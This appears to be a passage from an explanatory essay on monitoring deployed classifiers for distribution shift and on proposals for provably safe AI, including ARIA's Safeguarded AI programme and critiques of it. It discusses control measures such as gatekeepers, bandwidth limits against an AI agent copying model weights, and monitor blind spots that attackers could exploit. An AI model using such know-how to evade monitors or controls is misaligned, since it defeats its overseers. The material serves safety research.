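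*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states the general rule that no function of the inputs alone can detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same. The reasoning is the same as for two agent runs with the same record. Faster computers don't help here either, but labels do. If doctors find out whether 20 patients were ill, the classifier will have classified 18 of them correctly on average in the first world and 10 in the second.

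A monitor without labels can still work if engineers assume something about how the data change. One common assumption is label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. For example, during a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but its symptoms stay the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) shows how to detect label shift without new labels. The two-world example violates this assumption, because ill patients have different test results in the second world. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) likewise proves that its method detects a harmful shift, but only under assumptions about how the data change.

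### What the impossibility theorems assume

Adapting a classifier to new data without new labels can fail even if the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that guaranteeing success also requires the old and new inputs to be similar, and some single classifier of the chosen type to do well on both sets of data.

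One popular remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that could not be told apart using the available data, where reweighting greatly improved the result in one task and ruined it in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* adds that the number of examples needed can grow without limit even under strong assumptions.

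*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that, in several general settings, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the same image can come from either source, a detector that receives only the image has to misclassify some cases. Fang also notes that the conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice, and gives others under which detection is learnable.

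*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learning. The strict definition requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every possible data source. If the number may depend on the source, several of the negative results become positive. However, an engineer who doesn't know the source may not know when the detector has had enough examples.

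### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A hospital could use an ordinary statistical test every month to check whether its images still look like last year's. But if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 95%.

Sequential tests based on betting avoid this problem. In these tests, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new image before it arrives. The monitor gives every image a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and compares it with scores from a reference period. A score above the reference median multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25, and a score below it multiplies the money by 0.75. If nothing has changed, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the bet is fair.

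If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α dollars is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). Suppose the gambler stops on reaching that amount, which happens with probability q. Fair bets keep the average wealth at $1. The successful runs contribute at least q/α to that average, so q/α is at most 1, and q is at most α.

With α = 0.01, the alarm sounds at $100, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs.

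Now suppose that a worn lens raises the classifier's uncertainty, and 66% of scores fall in the upper half. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on average by

0.66 × ln 1.25 + 0.34 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.05

per image. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the gambler needs about 4.6/0.05 = 92 images to reach $100.

This assumes that the lens is worn from the first day. Before the lens wears out, the same bets reduce the logarithm of the wealth by about 0.032 per image, because a gain of 25% followed by a loss of 25% leaves less than the original amount. If the lens wears out only after 10,000 images, the gambler must first win back these losses, so the alarm sounds about 6,500 images later.

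Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the initial dollar among many gamblers. Each holds its share in cash until a different starting time, so the gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Later gamblers get smaller shares, which slows the alarm slightly. In the worn-lens example, the share set aside for image 10,001 would need about 370 images to grow to $100, if that gambler knew the right bet from the start. Liu and colleagues also prove that any test that limits the chance of a false alarm over unlimited time must have a delay that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

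### Detection delays in recent experiments

When the bets depend on how each new score ranks among others, statisticians call the gambler's wealth a conformal test martingale. The standard version adds each new score to the comparison set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that after a shift, this set fills up with scores from shifted images, so later ones look less unusual. Liu and colleagues instead use a fixed reference set and subtract a small amount from every bet to allow for errors in that set. When corrupted photos followed 8,000 clean ones, their test detected the change after a median of 51 photos, while an earlier test with a fixed reference set needed 245.

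None of this requires labels, but an alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the classifier may be just as accurate as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. One examines only the inputs, and the other uses labels to check the model's errors after adjusting for mild changes in the inputs.

| Input test | Error test | Likely explanation |
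|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild change in the inputs, which the adjustment handles |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different for the adjustment |
| No alarm | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and answers |

The middle row is the least certain, because both alarms can also sound when the inputs and the relation change together. When the relation changed in data on medical spending, the error test raised an alarm after about 116 cases on average. A method that tracked the model's failures directly took about 537 cases, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. Both figures assume that each label arrives immediately. If doctors learn the true diagnosis only after six months, the alarm comes six months later.

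*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of labels needed. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the method uses a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the error rate calculated from predicted labels is 12% on the unlabelled images and 13% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 20%. The method adds the 7-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 19%.

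Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photos, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled photos at each step. The average error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled photos raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm during the experiment, and it relied on assumptions about the classifier's confidence that are hard to check.

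The table brings these results together, though the tasks and false-alarm limits are too different for a ranking.

| Method | What changed | Labels | False-alarm limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Photos became corrupted | None | 5% | 51 photos |
| Prinster and colleagues | Relation in medical-spending data | All cases | 1% | 116 cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Photos became noisier | 1 in 16 | 25% | About 160 steps, or 2,560 photos |

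Part of the delay in the last row occurs because Zhang and colleagues measure the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error offsets a recent rise. If a classifier's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 25%, the average takes more than 330 further steps to pass 10%.

How well a monitor detects shifts also depends on the score it tracks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested monitors for classifiers that screen text for harmful content. With one shared setting, the monitor detected every shift for one family of language models but only 57% to 77% for another, whose scores varied widely even in normal use.

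Some shifts leave the scores unchanged. Suppose a model predicts people's weight from their height, and the score is the size of its error. If a taller population arrives whose weights follow the same rule, the errors look the same as before. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs shifts of this kind. The change in height is harmless to the model's users because the predictions are still accurate. But *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) warns that attackers could design shifts that a monitor that tracks these scores would miss.

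### Repairing the data or retraining the network

An alarm doesn't show what to repair. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce each change on older data with known labels to estimate both the model's current accuracy and how much a repair would improve it.

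The distinction also matters for a proof. Suppose a laboratory starts to report blood sugar in different units, so that a normal value arrives as 5.5 instead of 99. Converting the values to the old units returns the inputs to the region that the proof covers. The weights have not changed, so the old proof applies to them again.

If the patients themselves have changed, the engineers may have to retrain the network, which then needs a new proof. Some systems adjust their weights continuously, using unlabelled data as they arrive, and each adjustment creates a new network to verify. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) combines such systems with a monitor that detects when adaptation is no longer enough and the model should go offline.

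Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe verification as a one-time cost unless the model changes, and recommend incremental verification for models that engineers update regularly. One way to save work is to prove more than the application needs. Take the two-unit network

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x),

whose output is at most 1 for x between 0 and 1. Suppose the application only needs y ≤ 1.2. If an update moves each of the four numbers 2, −1, −2 and 1 by at most δ, the input of each unit moves by at most δx + δ, which is at most 2δ. The output therefore moves by at most 4δ. Any update with δ ≤ 0.05 is safe without a new proof.

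This rough bound is easy to compute, unlike the exact answer for a range of weights, which Wurm proved to be very hard in general. But in a network with many layers, each layer can enlarge the change it receives from the previous layer, so the bound may soon exceed any reasonable margin.

Engineers can also reuse the structure of the old proof. A branch-and-bound verifier often spends much of its time finding useful splits. For an updated network, it can start from the old proof's final cases and compute new bounds for each. If the old proof split the inputs into four cases in two rounds, the verifier had to bound seven sets (the whole region, its two halves and the four final cases), while the new run may need to bound only the final four.

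In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Shubham Ugare and colleagues measured the time saved. Their tool was on average 3.8 times faster than verifying from scratch for ACAS Xu networks, and 2.4 times faster for image classifiers. They tested modest updates, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. Retraining on another hospital's images may change a network much more, so the old cases may help less.

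A faster proof may still cover the wrong inputs. If engineers retrain the polyp network for a new endoscope but verify it only around the old images, the proof will apply to the new network only near images from an endoscope that is no longer used. The engineers also need to choose new regions to verify, and for local robustness this means that doctors must label new images.

### Monitoring duties and planned updates

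The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data about a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

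In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to it. In its guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. A manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

None of these rules requires a formal proof, but a manufacturer could make one a condition in its plan. For example, it could release a retrained polyp network only if a verifier proves the listed properties again and the network correctly outlines at least 85% of polyps in recent labelled images. The accuracy condition is necessary because the verifier would accept a network that is stable and wrong. The manufacturer therefore has to keep paying doctors to label new images, even in years when no monitor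 raises an alarm.

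## The proposal to require safety proofs for advanced AI

A manufacturer may choose to require a proof before updating its own system, but some researchers want proofs to be required before any powerful AI system is deployed. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to guarantee control over AI that matches or exceeds human abilities is to build systems that provably meet requirements people have written down. They reasoned that even a system far more intelligent than its makers cannot do what is mathematically impossible. A year later, David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and a large group of colleagues developed this idea into a framework they called "guaranteed safe AI".

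### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, checkable by others, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

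Suppose a company lets an AI system invest its cash reserve of $10,000. Each week the system picks one investment from an approved list. In the world model, every investment on the list loses $1,000 with probability at most 1/3 and otherwise earns $1,000. The specification is that the reserve has at most a 0.1% chance of *ever* running out.

The proof uses a danger score, V(n) = (½)ⁿ, where n is the reserve in thousands of dollars. The score is 1 when the money has run out and shrinks as the reserve grows. If the chosen investment loses money with probability q, the average score a week later is

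(1 − q)(½)ⁿ⁺¹ + q(½)ⁿ⁻¹ = (½ + 1.5q) V(n).

Since q is at most 1/3, the factor in brackets is at most 1, so the score never rises on average. The inequality that limited the gambler's winnings in the hospital's monitor therefore applies to this score too. If the score starts at (½)¹⁰, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1/1024, or just under 0.1%, whatever the system picks from the list. Such scores are called supermartingales. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), by Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme of that name, includes them among the kinds of evidence that a verifier could check.

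Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a scale. The scale for world models starts with having no explicit model. A neural network trained to simulate the world ranks higher, and a causal model audited by experts ranks higher still. A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks near the top. Specifications range from none, through learned judgements of what people approve of, to explicit formulas. Verification ranges from a few tests, through statistical estimates, to a proved limit on the probability of harm. A system can score well on one scale and badly on another. For example, a flawless proof about an unaudited simulator shows very little about the world.

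Many of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples need only a modest world model. They include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a given area or after a given date.

### Can anybody write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software.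 On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

He also points out that nobody sells a drone or a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

However, a world model does not have to be exact. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Ammann's programme, lists 22 theory projects in *Funded projects*. They share the aim of developing mathematical languages for models that "soundly over approximate" real systems. The drone proof was a small example, since it allowed the growth factor to be anything from 1.1 to 1.3.

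The difficulty, as with the drone, is choosing a range wide enough to hold in practice but narrow enough to be useful. This is one of five challenges for verified AI that Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry listed in 2022. They illustrated them with a car that brakes automatically when its camera network detects an obstacle.

| Challenge | Difficulty for the braking system | Suggested approach |
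|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody knows how many road users there will be or what they will do | Use probabilities where the evidence supports them and worst cases elsewhere |
| Writing the specification | No formula defines a pedestrian | Specify the distance the whole car must keep, then derive what the camera network has to get right |
| Modelling systems that learn | The network may have 60 million parameters, receive 1.8 million pixel values per image and keep changing | Prove properties of a simpler abstraction of the network |
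| Making verification fast enough | Camera, network, brakes and traffic together are too large to analyse at once | Verify the parts separately and combine the results |
| Designing for safety from the start | Methods that produce a correct system directly are still immature | Build from the specification, with protection at runtime |

Dickson cites this work to support his objections, and Seshia later became one of Dalrymple's co-authors. The two sides therefore largely agree on what is difficult, but disagree about whether researchers can overcome the difficulties soon enough, and for which systems.

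The answer probably depends on the system. Engineers have good equations for brakes and power grids and can measure how far reality departs from them, but nobody has comparable equations for how a voter will react to a news story.

### How much biology a DNA synthesiser needs

Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

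Even a perfect simulator would need to know the body's starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes, and a map of a living one would soon be out of date.

One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a much harder proposal than the real one, which only requires the synthesiser to refuse *certain* pathogens. If engineers list the forbidden sequences, they can prove that the machine's software never starts an order containing one. This proof is about strings in a four-letter alphabet and doesn't require simulating bodies, so it is more like the 2026 proofs about compiled libraries than a theory of biology.

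The reply works for Tegmark and Omohundro's example. It works less well for a stronger goal that Dickson quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues, which is to show that a sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". A new virus is not on any list, so the verifier has to predict what the virus would do to bound its risk. That requires the simulation that Dickson considers out of reach.

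Omohundro gave a more general answer in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted that moving to provably safe technology would be very hard, but argued that engineers should design systems so that somebody can verify their safety. The small reporting language for sales records followed this principle. Engineers can also apply it to a synthesiser, but they cannot redesign the human immune system to make it easier to model.

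### Are a few bounded actions enough?

Even if nobody can model all the harm an AI system might do, a guarantee could still cover the few actions that most of the serious harm depends on. Proved limits on an agent's actions already cover payments and file access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes similar limits for the computers that AI runs on, such as a verified network device that stops an AI agent from uploading more than a fixed amount of data.

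Such a limit can be very effective against the theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. With a proved limit of one gigabyte a day, copying the uncompressed weights through that connection would take at least 1,000 days, regardless of the thief's skill. If the weights were compressed to a tenth of their size, it would still take at least 100 days. The proof requires modeling the network device but not the AI system's intentions.

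The agenda also proposes verified logs, so that auditors can trust that the record is complete, and mechanisms that limit how fast agents on shared computers can pass information to each other. All of these properties concern quantities or events that a machine can record.

Dickson's hardest example is misinformation, where none of this helps much. A genuine photo with a misleading caption takes up less than a megabyte. Whether it misleads anyone depends on who sees it and what they already believe, and the chatbot's developers lack those facts because they can't know in advance where a user will post it. They also lack a specification, since people may not agree on whether a true picture out of context counts as misinformation.

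How far limits on actions can replace a general proof of safety therefore depends on which of these harms turns out to matter most, and formal methods cannot determine that.

### When the world changes after the proof

Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to hold only approximately and for short periods, and to need continuous inspection. The programme's design partly allows for this. Ammann wants monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the world model and report safety-relevant anomalies.

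Suppose the economy in the investment example worsens, and every approved investment now loses money with probability 0.4 instead of at most 1/3. The theorem is still true of the old world model, but with a reserve of $10,000, the probability of ever running out is now (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, which is 17 times the permitted risk.

A monitor can bet against the world model, as the hospital's monitor did, with the same $100 threshold. Suppose its money is multiplied by 1.2 after each losing week and by 0.9 after each winning week. If the probability of a loss is 0.4, the logarithm of its money grows by only about 0.0097 a week on average, so the monitor takes about 474 weeks, or nine years, to reach the threshold and raise the alarm. But if the reserve runs out, it will usually do so within the first two years.

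Monitoring protects best against large changes because they are easier to detect. If losses became the normal outcome, with a probability of 0.6, a monitor with suitable bets would detect the change in about 31 weeks, while the reserve would last about 50 weeks on average. For small changes, the company needs a safety margin in the original proof, such as a larger starting reserve. With $20,000, the risk is only 0.03% even in the worse economy.

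Another problem is checking that a correct proof applies to the machine that is delivered. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine in the laboratory is the one described in the maker's published proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. The user of a chatbot on somebody else's servers cannot inspect anything. He concludes that such proofs would require access to hardware, source code and design documents that the leading AI companies are unlikely to give.

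Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its private keys if anybody tampers with it, so a valid signature from the machine would be evidence that nobody had opened it. This helps, but it adds another assumption about the physical world, that the tamper sensor works. Ammann treats the whole problem as unsolved and names several fields that might contribute, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its system without revealing the system.

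### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 as the most ambitious attempt to put the proposal into practice. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI control a system such as an energy network only if its safety was mathematically guaranteed. He hoped successful demonstrations would create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

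| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded and fully funded |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop the necessary AI | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | Early projects run to completion, but new funding goes to cybersecurity |
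| Effect on policy | Consensus on gatekeepers for powerful AI | Faster improvements in society's resilience |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first changes to the programme. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team to train AI for the programme had become less valuable, because general-purpose models would probably acquire most of the same skills. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

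The programme had also relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that progress has falsified it. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anybody can download a comparable model and run it without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme is due to end in 2027 and has so far produced mostly theory, tools in development and preparatory studies. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA does not yet list a finished system with a proved guarantee among its results.

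ARIA cancelled the most relevant tests of guaranteed safe AI before they took place, so this does not count as a failed test of the approach. But the leading attempt to carry out the proposal no longer relies on early agreement that advanced AI must come with a safety proof. It now mainly uses AI to prove properties of other software.

### Do cheap proofs change the answer?

The new focus has a better record. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the effort of writing proofs, which AI has since greatly reduced. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favours a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

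Some of the new projects concern the software that AI runs on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes *Keystone*, a project that aims to verify the programs that serve language models to users. The call that funds it states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Several customers' requests often share one graphics processor, so a bug in the serving software could reveal one customer's data to another.

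Another project is testing this approach on older code. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, is attempting to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel on a schedule that would be impossible by hand. The code performs the handshake for WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. If the attempt fails, Galois will document where the tools or the AI fell short. The kernel has roughly 40 million lines, so even complete success would cover about 0.003% of it.

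Dickson had already accepted that AI would make proofs easier to write, but he doubted that it would help as much with world models and specifications. He argued that an AI with expert-level skills only adds more experts to fields where experts have already spent millions of hours. He may have underestimated the effect of scale. AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although that field also had plenty of human expertise. AI could draft and compare far more world models than any human team.

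The argument is stronger where the obstacle is measurement, because a laboratory cannot observe several years of a disease in 11 days, no matter how many models the AI has drafted. Writing the right specification also remains difficult, as the high error rates in formal statements by both AI and humans showed.

For this reason, part of the programme Ammann directs develops ways for people to examine specifications and assumptions. These include tools for finding edge cases and hidden assumptions, and methods for determining which risks the people affected would accept.

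According to *Safeguarded AI*, teams funded under ARIA's latest call will build verified security software in eight-week cycles and state their assumptions clearly. A separate group will then attack each system. A successful attack may reveal a false assumption about the world, which a proof checker cannot detect.
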